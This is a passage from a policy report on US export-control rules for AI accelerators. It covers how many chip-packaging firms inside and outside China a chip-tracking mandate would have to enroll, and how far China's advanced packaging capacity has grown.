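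That second request exposes an odd difference in how the rule treats foundries and OSATs. A foundry's statement counts only if the foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The bureau set no such condition for approved OSATs and restricted them only by where they are headquartered. Read literally, the rule would let Amkor vouch for a chip it packaged in Shanghai but would not let TSMC vouch for one it packaged in China. A mandate that listed plants instead of companies would avoid both problems.

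Several of the other requests were for exemptions:

- Small chips: the association wanted to exclude chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and suggested limiting this to chips without HBM if the bureau was worried.
- Test chips: it wanted to exclude chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes and gets back after packaging.
- Shared wafers: it wanted to exclude multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. As a fallback, it proposed a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user.

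The shared-wafer exemption is the riskiest. At two dies per package, 600 dies make 300 packages. A buyer who joined one run a month under five company names could get enough dies for 18,000 packages a year. A yearly limit across related customers would be safer than a limit per run, but someone would still have to find out which customers were related.

The association also asked the bureau to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory keep the layers of a chip even. Excluding them would not change the density-times-area estimate, which doesn't involve counting the transistors on the die. It could change the count when a company works from the layout file, because the bureau tells companies to include "both active and passive" transistors without mentioning dummies.

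The bureau next amended this part of the rule in April 2026, changing only a date.

### The designer deadline and the November 2026 changes

Authorized designers originally had to apply for full approval by April 13, 2026 to keep their status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. The bureau wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

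From January 2027, a designer with a pending application keeps its status for 180 days after it applied. A company that applied on December 31, 2026, would therefore be covered until June 29, 2027. If a company applied in May 2026, its 180 days would have run out before the new year, and on a literal reading it would lose its status immediately if the bureau had not yet decided. It would then have to rely on a foundry's or packager's transistor count, or apply for a license.

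The due diligence rule has outlasted the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration released one day earlier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing that scheme and stopped enforcing it, but Miller & Chevalier confirmed in mid-2026 that the due diligence rule was still in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the scheme on November 19, 2026. This newer rule is mostly about Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centers, but it also changed the presumption.

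The bureau left chip designers in places where accelerators need a license with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The same rule extended the license requirement for accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

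The South Korean newspaper ETNews described the approved-packager route as a "fast track" and reported that the bureau had sharply narrowed it to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The newspaper expected the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers. That expectation suggests that a place on the list had been worth money, because it let listed companies take orders from designers the bureau had not vetted.

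It also suggests a limit to what packagers can vouch for. A packager can count transistors correctly without knowing who is behind a newly founded design company in Singapore. A mandate that relies on attestation would need a separate check on the customer, and the packager may not be the best company to do it.

The new license requirement also affects where accelerators can be packaged. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept an exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing. Under its 2025 terms, the exception covers private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries unless their ultimate parent is based in one. An approved designer's accelerator dies could therefore go to ASE's Malaysian plant without a license, but not to the Penang plant of Tongfu, a Chinese company. This ownership condition steers accelerators away from Chinese-owned packagers more than the approved list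 does.

There is no sign that the list itself has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) had the same 24 names in June 2025, and the April 2026 amendment did not change that part of the regulations. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still included the application process in July 2026. The November rule amends the part that contains the list, but the bureau's summary mentions no additions or removals. The bureau is taking comments on that rule until January 19, 2027, so the terms on which it trusts packagers could change again.

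## Counting how many packagers would have to enroll

Outside China, a packaging mandate would have to enroll about four firms to cover those that package accelerators in volume today, about six to cover every firm with a suitable line, and perhaps 10 to 15 to cover those that could start within two years. These are estimates based on customer orders, memory shipments and known equipment, because no public source gives a count. Including China would add at least one firm to the first figure, SJ Semiconductor, which had orders from Huawei according to a 2025 DIGITIMES report.

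### Three groups of firms

The count includes only firms that join logic dies to HBM or could plausibly learn to. Companies under common control count once, so ASE and its subsidiary SPIL are one firm. A company goes in the first two groups only if there is evidence such as a customer's order, a delivery of HBM or a packaging method that has already produced accelerators. A brochure that advertises advanced packaging is not enough.

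Intel is the hardest firm to classify. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper report that some of TSMC's overflow is going to Intel's plants in Malaysia. Analysts pointed to about $1.3 billion of HBM shipped to Malaysia, compared with less than $3 billion to Taiwan. They believe only Intel can join HBM to other chips at scale in Malaysia. If Intel were only mounting TSMC's joined assemblies on substrates, the HBM would already be attached when the parts arrived. The separate HBM shipments suggest that Intel is joining the chips itself.

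This evidence is circumstantial, since some of the memory may only have passed through a Malaysian warehouse. But capacity estimates in wafers per month would not have revealed Intel, so a regulator looking for packagers should also check where HBM is shipped.

| Group | Firm | Main sites for this work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In volume now | TSMC | Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung and Tainan, Taiwan | Packages most of the world's leading accelerators |
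| In volume now | ASE, including SPIL | Kaohsiung and Taichung, Taiwan | Does some chip-on-wafer work for TSMC and is starting its own full-process lines |
| In volume now | Amkor | Incheon, South Korea | Has orders from Nvidia, according to DIGITIMES |
| In volume now | Intel | Malaysia; New Mexico, United States | HBM shipments to Malaysia, according to TrendForce |
| Suitable line | Samsung | Cheonan, South Korea | Used its I-Cube method to build Baidu's Kunlun accelerator, which has HBM |
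| Suitable line | Powertech | Hsinchu County, Taiwan | Has a rival to CoWoS-L and orders from several US AI chip firms, according to TrendForce |
| Possible entrant | UMC | Singapore | Already makes interposers |
| Possible entrant | SK hynix | Icheon, South Korea | Makes HBM and has the bonding equipment to stack it |
| Possible entrant | Micron | Singapore | Makes HBM and is adding packaging capacity for it |
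| Possible entrant | GlobalFoundries | New York, United States | Is setting up an advanced packaging center |
| Possible entrant | Rapidus | Chitose, Japan | Has a pilot line for packaging |
| Possible entrant | Silicon Box | Singapore | Packages chiplets on large panels |

The first group has an estimated four firms, with a reasonable range of three to five. Without the HBM shipments, Intel would drop to the second group. Samsung would move into the first group if its current accelerator orders turned out to be large.

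ASE belongs in the first group mainly because of its work for TSMC. In StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earnings call, managers put full-process packaging at 10 percent of ASE's leading-edge packaging and testing revenue for 2026. MarketBeat's *ASE Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) gives the amount as about $300 million. On that call, an analyst asked whether the full-process lines would package accelerators in 2027 or mostly server processors. Joseph Tung, ASE's finance chief, said the business would grow substantially and gain customers but did not say which chips it would handle.

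Amkor's place in the count is also less certain than its size suggests. In StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), Amkor's managers described near-term demand for packaging with silicon interposers as modest. The company's high-density fan-out packaging, which uses fine wiring layers instead, was already in volume production.

The third group involves the most guesswork. Each firm has some of the equipment or experience, but none has shown that it can finish accelerators in volume. UMC may be the closest, since it already makes the interposers and AsiaAI.FYI reports that it is picking up overflow business from TSMC. Some of these firms may never enter the market, and a Taiwanese or South Korean OSAT missing from the table could enter before them. The range of 10 to 15 allows for a few mistakes in either direction.

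All six firms in the first two groups are among the 24 on the US list of approved packagers, so the US government has already vetted them. They are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### How the number changes with the goal

Enrolling TSMC alone would cover most of the world's accelerators. DIGITIMES forecast that about 8 percent of high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2025 would use CoWoS-like packaging from other firms, which leaves about 92 percent for TSMC. If capacity at other firms grows and half of it goes to server processors, TSMC's share of the total outside China would be about 84 percent at the end of 2026. A government that only wants a rough count of new accelerators could start with TSMC and estimate the rest.

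A limit on uncovered accelerators requires many more firms. Suppose that the mandate may miss no more than 100,000 accelerators a year. At 16 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, a line can make that many with:

100,000 ÷ (16 × 12 × 0.95) ≈ 550 wafers per month

That is about 0.3 percent of the combined capacity of TSMC and the other packagers outside China. The next table assumes a capacity of 50,000 wafers per month outside TSMC, with half of each firm's lines packaging accelerators. It assigns 22,500 wafers each to ASE and Amkor, and the other 5,000 to Samsung and Powertech together. This split is a guess, since none of the four publishes its capacity.

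| Enrolled firms | Uncovered accelerator work, wafers per month | Uncovered accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 25,000 | 4.6 million |
| TSMC and ASE | 13,750 | 2.5 million |
| TSMC, ASE and Amkor | 2,500 | 460,000 |
| TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Powertech | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out Intel because its EMIB method has no interposer wafers to count, but HBM shipments give a rough check. If each accelerator takes eight stacks, 100,000 accelerators take 800,000. $1.3 billion of HBM would include at least that many stacks if each cost $1,625 or less, and in 2025 stacks usually cost several hundred dollars. So if Intel used most of that memory in Malaysia, it would exceed the limit by itself.

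A limit of one million uncovered accelerators would therefore require four firms to enroll: TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel. A limit of 100,000 would require all six, and a single unlisted plant running a line of 550 wafers per month would still exceed it.

The figures in the table are upper bounds because they assume the lines run full all year. ASE's revenue suggests a much smaller number for 2026. If ASE charged $1,000 for each full-process package and half of those packages were accelerators, $300 million in revenue would correspond to 300,000 packages, including 150,000 accelerators. That is far below the two million the table implies for ASE, but still over the limit.

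If interposers were twice as large, only about six would fit on a wafer, and a line would need about 1,460 wafers per month to make 100,000 accelerators. Each accelerator would also be more powerful, so a limit measured in total computing power would stay useful longer than one measured in packages.

Firms in the second group have to enroll even if they package few accelerators now. If Samsung and Powertech stayed out and put all 5,000 wafers into accelerators, they could make about 910,000 a year.

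### One step or every step

The count of six includes only the packagers that join the logic dies to the HBM. A mandate that also enrolled every firm doing on-substrate work and final testing would cover roughly twice as many.

Including on-substrate work adds few known companies, since the ones TrendForce lists as doing it for TSMC (ASE, SPIL and Amkor) are already counted. Smaller companies may take some of this work as the large OSATs reach capacity, but nobody has published a list of them.

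Including testing companies would raise the count. KYEC tests AI chips in large numbers, and six companies on the US list mostly do testing. If all seven handled accelerators, the total would reach 13, but it is probably lower because some of the six may test only phone or car chips.

The regulator could license only six firms and reach the others through those firms' contracts. If the joining plant stays responsible for each record until the final tester closes it, its operator will want written commitments from the companies that do the later steps. The contracts would have to let inspectors into those companies' plants, since a tester with no license to lose might otherwise refuse them entry.

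### Why firms and sites need separate counts

A company can sign an agreement, pay a fine and answer for its subsidiaries, but the bonding machines, scrap bins and HBM stocks are at individual plants, often in different countries. Together, the six firms in the first two groups have at least 11 sites for this work, and all 12 firms in the table have at least 17. The true numbers are probably higher, because some of these sites have several buildings and ASE keeps adding more.

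A monthly visit to each of the 11 sites would mean 132 visits a year, which a small inspectorate could manage. Full-time witnesses for scrap would require more staff, and how many would depend on the number of sites and shifts, not the number of companies.

Penalties also work better when they apply to a single site. If a regulator suspended all of TSMC, most of the world's accelerator production would stop. TSMC knows no government would want this, so the threat is weak. Suspending one building in Taichung would be expensive for TSMC but bearable for everyone else. The regulator should therefore approve the company first and then license each site separately.

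The number of sites will grow even if no new firm enters. In July, ASE's managers said they set up automated lines in Taiwan first and then transfer them abroad, according to StatementDog. The company and production method stay the same after a transfer, but a different government controls access to the plant. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* describes Intel as expanding its packaging facilities in the United States, South Korea and Malaysia. If Amkor and TSMC both open their Arizona plants on schedule, the United States will go from two sites in the table to four by 2029.

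### How long a new line takes

A firm that already has a suitable building probably needs 14 to 17 months to go from ordering machines to packaging accelerators in volume. Waiting for the equipment takes about half of that time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported in October 2026 that lead times had stretched to eight months, which fits the seven to nine months suppliers gave in July.

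The rest is spent tuning the line and qualifying it with customers. ASE's full-process lines were still at this stage in April, and the company did not expect much revenue from them until the fourth quarter. That suggests a company with decades of experience needs six to nine months to go from installation to volume production. ASE's panel line is on a similar schedule, with a pilot line ready for customers to qualify by April 2026 and small volumes expected in 2027.

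A firm without a building needs much longer. Amkor's Arizona campus will take about three years from groundbreaking to production, if it opens on schedule. ASE has said that the availability of suitable buildings is one of the main limits on its growth, and MarketBeat reports that two-thirds of the increase in ASE's 2026 spending plan, as of April, was for buildings and facilities. This is why ASE buys existing plants, which can save a year or more.

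Good yields also take time. TSMC says the yield on its large CoWoS packages exceeds 98 percent. TrendForce cites reports that the packaging yield for Intel's EMIB-T is approaching 90 percent, while the substrate maker Unimicron is still working toward an initial substrate yield of about 50 percent. Packagers can discard a bad substrate before attaching anything to it, but a failure after bonding usually wastes the logic dies and the HBM too.

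A government that badly wants unmonitored accelerators may not wait for better yields, as a commercial customer would. At a 60 percent yield, a plant would need about 870 wafers per month, instead of 550, to make 100,000 accelerators a year. The plant would also waste a great deal of HBM, which might be harder to replace than the wafers. But it could skip months of customer qualification, so a regulator should treat a line as capable once the machines are running, even if no well-known customer has approved it.

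The fastest way to start packaging accelerators is to convert an existing line that packages server processors. No packager has said how long this takes, but a few months seems plausible because the machines are already installed.

### Concentration and its limits

The case for regulating at this stage depends on only a few firms being able to do the work. ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, told investors in July that very few manufacturers can produce the hardware that AI requires. He was promoting his own company, but independent analysts largely agree. Yole Group, a market research firm, still considers CoWoS dominant in 2026, with ASE's and Amkor's methods expanding and Intel's EMIB the most credible bridge-based alternative. All of these methods belong to firms in the first group.

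New entrants also depend on suppliers that a regulator can watch. Outside China, only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume. The dependence on foundries for silicon interposers, which Patel and colleagues described in 2023, is a weaker check, because a packager that uses a fan-out method still needs HBM but can build the wiring layers itself.

The case against is that investment and customer demand are moving the work to other packagers. *AI packaging race heats up* (Wang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's largest OSATs plan $14.6 billion of capital spending. An earlier article, *AI fuels OSAT pricing power as chip packaging orders fill through 2027* (Wang, 2026), found that customers had quickly filled the capacity added in 2026 and were reserving more beyond 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC may also raise its CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent, which would make other packagers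 more attractive.

Some customers also have technical reasons to leave. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reports that some cloud companies are considering a move from CoWoS to EMIB because their chips need ever larger packages. TSMC is not trying hard to stop this. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, has welcomed competitors that add packaging capacity, since more packaging lets TSMC sell more logic wafers.

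Capacity is spreading quickly, but the list of firms is growing slowly. In 2024, DIGITIMES named TSMC, ASE and Amkor as the three major suppliers of CoWoS and similar packaging. Two years later, the comparable list has six names. The additions are Intel, Samsung and Powertech, all large companies that were already packaging chips. The real change is smaller, because Intel and Samsung had suitable methods in 2024 and lacked only large outside orders. A regulator could keep up with one or two new firms a year.

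The pace could also slow. TrendForce expects the severe shortage of this kind of packaging to ease slightly by 2027, and a firm with no experience may then struggle to find customers. A mandate would counteract this by giving unenrolled firms customers who care less about price.

The concentration argument is therefore sound for a mandate that aims to cover most production. It is much weaker for a mandate that aims to limit uncovered accelerators to 100,000, because one small uncovered line can exceed that limit.

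### How often to revise the register

A yearly revision would be too slow, because a firm could order machines just after one revision and be tuning its production line before the next. Figures for known firms also go out of date quickly, since forecasts put ASE and Amkor together at 17,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 and at least 40,000 a year later.

The regulator should update its records of sites and capacity every quarter and review the list of possible entrants once a year. Packagers and equipment makers should also report orders for bonding machines when they sign them. At current lead times, this would give the regulator at least seven months' notice before the machines arrived, and probably more than a year before volume production. Secondhand machines have no such lead time, so their sellers should report sales too.

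The regulator can't tell from equipment orders when a plant switches an existing line from server processors to accelerators. To detect these switches, it needs monthly delivery reports from the HBM makers. When a plant receives HBM for the first time, the regulator should visit within weeks.

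## Assessing China's advanced packaging capacity

SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, is the only company in China that clearly packages AI chips on silicon interposers in volume. It probably processes between 3,000 and 9,000 interposer wafers per month, while TSMC and the other packagers outside China will probably have capacity for about 180,000 per month at the end of 2026. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are larger, but there is little public evidence that any of them joins logic dies to HBM in volume. Chinese packagers announced many new plants in 2026, but most of the plants are unlikely to add output before 2028.

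### SJ Semiconductor, the main producer

SMIC, China's largest foundry, and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014, according to Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026). SMIC sold its 55.87 percent stake for $397 million in 2021, and the company now has no controlling shareholder. The Chinese state is still involved, however. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports backing from the "Big Fund", the central government's chip investment fund. The largest shareholder before the listing was an investment fund from the city of Wuxi, with 10.89 percent, according to 陈 and 李 (2025) in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, a broker's digest of the prospectus. The shares began trading in Shanghai on April 21, 2026, the date set in the company's listing announcement.

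SJ Semiconductor's half-year report for 2026 gives the stage that each of its packaging methods has reached:

| Method | How it connects the dies | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SmartPoser-Si | Silicon interposer | Large-scale production |
| SmartPoser-RDL | Interposer of polymer and fine wiring | Small-scale trial production |
| SmartPoser-BD | Small silicon bridges inside the interposer | Full process verified |
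| SmartPoser-3DIC-BP | Dies stacked on tiny solder bumps | Large-scale production |
| SmartPoser-3DIC-HB | Dies stacked with direct copper-to-copper bonds | Full process verified |

The Si, RDL and BD methods correspond roughly to TSMC's CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L. Only the Si method is in large-scale production. "Verified" means the company has run the whole process successfully, which is well short of shipping thousands of packages to a customer.

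陈 and 李 report that SJ Semiconductor earned about 85 percent of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging in 2024. The industry uses "2.5D" for packages that connect dies side by side through an interposer. TrendForce puts the company's share of the world market at about 8 percent in the same year. Together the two figures give mainland China's share of the world market:

8 ÷ 85 ≈ 9.4 percent

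That share has probably fallen since. SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging, the segment that includes its 2.5D work, rose from RMB 86 million in 2022 to RMB 2.08 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it was RMB 1.83 billion, up only 2.6 percent from a year earlier. TSMC's CoWoS capacity is forecast to grow by about two-thirds over 2026.

The segment's revenue also allows a rough estimate of wafers. RMB 1.83 billion over six months is about $45 million a month. SJ Semiconductor charges a processing fee for wafers that its customers supply, so its price does not include the logic dies. If the fee is between $5,000 and $15,000 a wafer, which is an assumption, the range is:

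$45 million ÷ $15,000 = 3,000 wafers per month

$45 million ÷ $5,000 = 9,000 wafers per month

Some of the revenue comes from packages for phones and other consumer products, so the number of wafers for accelerators is lower. But even 3,000 wafers per month is more than five times the 550 needed to make 100,000 large accelerators a year.

TrendForce reports that SJ Semiconductor's largest customer provides over 70 percent of its revenue and its top five over 90 percent. Huawei, which DIGITIMES named as a customer in 2025, is the most likely candidate for the largest customer. Hygon, a Chinese designer of server processors and AI chips, may also be a customer. A legal opinion from the law firm Haiwen & Partners, *关于盛合晶微半导体有限公司（SJ Semiconductor Corporation）首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之参与战略配售的投资者专项核查的法律意见书* (2026), names Hygon as a strategic investor in the share listing. Chip designers sometimes invest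 in a supplier to secure capacity, but the investment doesn't prove that Hygon also buys packaging.

SJ Semiconductor has been on the US Entity List since December 18, 2020, so suppliers need a Commerce Department license to sell it items covered by US export rules. The listing does not stop customers from buying its services, but the company warns investors that some may choose to buy less.

### What the three largest OSATs can do

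JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have the staff, money and customers to become accelerator packagers, but they earn most of their revenue from other work.

| Company | CoWoS-class process | Accelerator customers | Revenue from it | US Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | Silicon interposer, in volume | Huawei, according to DIGITIMES | RMB 1.83 billion in the first half of 2026, including some phone packaging | Since December 2020 |
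| JCET | XDFOI, based on fan-out wiring | None confirmed | No separate figure known | No listing known |
| Tongfu | 2.5D under development, volume unclear | AMD, but probably not for joining HBM | No separate figure known | No listing known |
| Huatian | 2.5D, moving toward volume | None confirmed | No separate figure known | No listing known |

JCET has the strongest claim of the three. It announced in January 2023 that XDFOI, its method for connecting several dies through fine wiring layers, had entered volume production. A method like this could connect a logic die to HBM, but JCET has not identified an accelerator that uses it.

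JCET's newest facility is aimed partly at products other than AI accelerators. *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand* (Li, 2026) reports that it opened in Jiangyin in June 2026. Power modules feed electricity to AI chips, and co-packaged optics (CPO) puts optical links beside a processor or network switch. Both products go into AI data centers, so a company can truthfully advertise a plant as "AI packaging" even if it packages no accelerators.

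Tongfu has the most experience with a leading foreign designer, because it packages AMD's processors in Suzhou and Penang. Liao, an analyst of Chinese industry, writes in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that Penang has passed validation for a package with several dies made on a 3-nanometer process. That work is difficult, but it does not show that the plant can join logic dies to HBM. TSMC does the interposer work for AMD's leading accelerators, so Tongfu's growing AI orders from AMD are more likely to involve server processors, on-substrate assembly or testing.

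Huatian seems furthest behind. Liao says the company is spending about RMB 10 billion on the second phase of an advanced packaging base, partly to speed up mass production of 2.5D packages. That aim suggests Huatian doesn't yet have a large 2.5D business.

### The 20-company survey and the smaller entrants

Li counts 20 Chinese OSATs that are moving into advanced packaging. "Advanced packaging" is such a broad term that this count is a poor estimate of how many could package an AI accelerator.

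Silicon Integrity is an example of a small company with a relevant process. It says its 2.5D method, which uses wiring layers as the interposer, passed a customer's qualification in 2024 and entered low-volume production. But Bamboo Works' *Semiconductor firm Silicon Integrity Semiconductor applies for HK listing* reports revenue of only RMB 475 million for the latest half year and a net loss of RMB 207 million. Any accelerator business the company has must be small. Still, a government that wanted a second domestic supplier could cover its losses.

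Union Semiconductor, based in Hefei, has mostly worked on display chips. In July 2026 one of its subsidiaries launched a project in Shanghai for AI servers and high-performance computing, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026). The subsidiary plans to spend at least RMB 7.5 billion on fine-pitch bonding, dense wiring layers and large packages that combine different dies. Accelerators need these technologies, but the project includes research as well as production, so the company probably has to develop some of them first.

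Forehope, an OSAT in Ningbo, is planning a 2.5D line as part of an RMB 10.3 billion base. The base is meant for car chips, analog chips and AI processors in devices outside data centers. The line might be able to package accelerators later, though Forehope has announced no such product.

Biwin, by contrast, packages memory. Yicai's *China’s Biwin Jumps on USD670 Million Plan to Expand Memory Packaging Capacity* (2026) reports that the company will spend RMB 4.5 billion on the third phase of its plant in Guangdong province. Companies like Biwin would matter more to a mandate if they learned to stack HBM or attach memory to logic dies.

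If China joined a mandate, the regulator could begin by enrolling SJ Semiconductor and inspecting JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Union, Forehope and Silicon Integrity belong on a list of possible entrants. The remaining companies need their equipment checked but don't need full-time inspectors.

### What the 2026 projects could add, and when

TrendForce counted nearly ten advanced packaging projects announced from May to July 2026, totaling almost RMB 40 billion in investment. This total is a poor guide to accelerator capacity because it includes RMB 4 billion for a plant that will package car and power chips, RMB 3 billion for Huatian's memory packaging in Nanjing, and RMB 2 billion for a plant in Sichuan whose products include display-chip packages.

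TrendForce's count, which it calls incomplete, also appears to omit SJ Semiconductor's two largest projects. The company broke ground on both during those three months, and together they will cost almost RMB 20 billion. The eight projects that TrendForce describes add up to RMB 36.1 billion, so its total is too small to include these two as well.

| Company and project | Investment (RMB billion) | Main use | When it could add output |
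|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor, existing Jiangyin site | 8.4 | Multi-chip packaging | No date given, but probably the earliest |
| SJ Semiconductor, new Jiangyin site | 9.8 | Wafer processing and packaging | Construction began in May 2026; probably 2028 or later |
| SJ Semiconductor, Shanghai | 10 | Stacked dies | Construction began in June 2026; probably 2028 or later |
| JCET, Shanghai | 7.8 | AI servers and graphics processors | Second half of 2028 or 2029 |
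| Tongfu, four projects | 4.4 | Memory, cars, computing | About 2029 |
| Union Semiconductor, Shanghai | At least 7.5 | AI servers | No date given |
| Forehope, Ningbo | 10.3 | AI devices and car chips | In stages over eight years |

陈 and 李 report that a project at SJ Semiconductor's existing site will add 16,000 wafers per month of multi-chip packaging once it is finished. A second project, for more densely connected stacks of dies, will add 4,000. Jiangsu province has listed the larger project as a major project since 2023, so some of the machines may already be running, and adding all 16,000 wafers to the company's present output could count some of that capacity twice. With both projects complete, SJ Semiconductor would have capacity for between 20,000 and 29,000 wafers per month, about the same as ASE's forecast capacity for the end of 2026.

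The schedule for JCET's new Shanghai plant is uncertain. TrendForce says the first phase will enter production in the second half of 2028, but Shen (2026), in *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*, gives the same date for completion of the building and its equipment. ASE has needed months to tune newly installed lines, so a plant completed in late 2028 might not produce much until 2029. The second phase has no fixed date, and Yicai reports that JCET will time it according to demand, technology and progress on the first phase.

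Tongfu's plan adds even less accelerator capacity than its price suggests. TrendForce's *China's OSATs Step Up* (2026) reports that the company wants to raise RMB 4.4 billion for four projects, mostly to expand processes it already uses. Only one of the four covers computing and communications, while the others cover memory, car chips and wafer-level packaging. Each project may take three years to build.

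None of these newer plants has a published wafer capacity. SJ Semiconductor's 16,000-wafer project gives a rough conversion rate:

RMB 8.4 billion ÷ 16,000 wafers per month = RMB 525,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity

At that rate, JCET's RMB 7.8 billion would buy capacity for about 15,000 wafers per month. Together, JCET's and Union's Shanghai plants and SJ Semiconductor's two new sites cost RMB 35.1 billion, enough for about 67,000 wafers per month. These estimates could be too low, because the RMB 8.4 billion also pays for bumping 80,000 wafers per month (putting solder contacts on dies), so the packaging lines alone cost less than RMB 525,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. They could also be too high, because stacking dies needs more expensive machines and the new plants will make other products too.

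If every project went ahead and fully equipped its buildings, China could have advanced packaging capacity of roughly 80,000 to 100,000 wafers per month around 2030. TSMC had about that much in early 2026 and may reach 200,000 in 2027.

### How far China is behind Taiwan

SJ Semiconductor has nearly caught up on the size of its silicon interposers but is far behind on volume.

| | SJ Semiconductor | TSMC |
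|---|---|---|
| Largest silicon interposer, in lithography exposures | About 3 | 3.3 |
| Method for larger packages | Six-exposure bridge process developed, not yet in volume | CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R in production |
| Packaging yield | No public figure known | Above 98 percent on large packages |
| Wafers per month | 3,000 to 9,000, estimated from revenue | About 130,000 at the end of 2026, forecast |

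SJ Semiconductor says there is no generation gap between its silicon-interposer technology and that of the world's leaders. The claim is fair on size, since the company can put more than ten dies on an interposer and build finished packages over 75 millimeters on each side. But TSMC's customers have been moving to CoWoS-L for their largest accelerators, and SJ Semiconductor's equivalent is not in volume production. In the first half of 2026, the company finished developing a bridge process for interposers six times the area a lithography tool can expose at once. It still has to qualify a customer's product and then reach a good yield.

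Yield is the hardest of these measures to judge from outside. SJ Semiconductor's gross margin rose from about 7 percent in 2022 to 32 percent in the first half of 2025, by which time multi-chip packaging made up more than half of its revenue. The company would struggle to earn that much if it ruined many packages. But the margin is weak evidence of how often logic dies and memory are damaged, because the customer owns the dies and may bear part of the loss. Liao lists yield control among the areas where Chinese packagers still lag.

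A low yield would hurt China more than Taiwan, because Chinese companies cannot easily replace the HBM lost in failed assemblies.

Taiwan also has several companies that can do this work, so TSMC's customers could turn to ASE in a disruption, though they would have to wait for it to qualify their products. No other Chinese company has shown that it could take over SJ Semiconductor's volume if SJ's main plant lost its supply of a critical material.

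### Dependence on foreign tools and materials

Packaging equipment usually has to meet less demanding requirements than similar machines in a chip factory. For example, a through-silicon via is micrometers wide, while the smallest features on an advanced logic die measure tens of nanometers or less. Chinese toolmakers have therefore found it easier to enter packaging than to replace the most advanced equipment for making logic dies.

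| Task | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research (US), SPTS (UK, owned by KLA of the US) | Naura, AMEC |
| Copper plating and cleaning | Lam Research (US), Ebara (Japan) | ACM Research Shanghai |
| Grinding and dicing | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Hwatsing |
| Placing and bonding dies | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Hong Kong and Singapore) | Piotech, mainly for bonding whole wafers |
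| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | Skyverse |

AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) reports that Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing are expanding quickly in packaging equipment. The newsletter doesn't report how many machines they have sold to accelerator packagers, which would show how far they have replaced foreign suppliers.

SJ Semiconductor's research projects suggest that it still relies mostly on foreign equipment. In mid-2026, the company had Chinese grinding and dicing machines for multi-chip packages and Chinese materials for its silicon-interposer packages in trial production. A broader project to replace foreign equipment and materials was still being verified, and one of its goals was to identify the foreign technologies that would be hardest to replace. The company would have little reason to run these trials if it already used mostly Chinese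 machines. It also settles some of its purchases and sales in yen and euros, which suggests that it still buys from Japan and Europe.

Precision die bonders are probably the hardest machines to replace. They must place many dies within about a micrometer of the right position, quickly and without damage, and one error can ruin a package that contains several expensive parts. Hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper, is even more demanding, so the planned 3D lines depend more on foreign equipment than the existing interposer lines do.

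#### Substrates and other materials

A large accelerator also needs a large, flat substrate with many layers of wiring. DIGITIMES's *Leading Interconnect Semiconductor starts Shenzhen advanced packaging substrate plant* (2026) describes a project to make such substrates for AI chips. Leading Interconnect, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese company Zhen Ding, will spend at least RMB 12 billion and add four factories. Because of this ownership, the plant would reduce China's substrate imports without making the supply fully Chinese. Most high-end substrates also contain an insulating film that comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

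Packagers need other specialized materials. Temporary adhesives hold a wafer to a carrier while a machine grinds it thin, and underfill protects the solder joints beneath the dies. Liao names Dinglong and PhiChem as Chinese candidates for the adhesives, and PhiChem, Darbond and others for underfill and molding compounds. Customers take a long time to approve new materials because a package that works when it leaves the plant can still crack after a year of heating and cooling.

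Chinese companies are also trying to replace conventional substrates with glass. WG Tech has begun delivering samples or small batches of glass with metal-filled holes, according to Liao. The display maker BOE has experience with large glass panels that could help. These products still have problems with warping, reliability and cost, so they are unlikely to solve a substrate shortage before the new packaging plants open.

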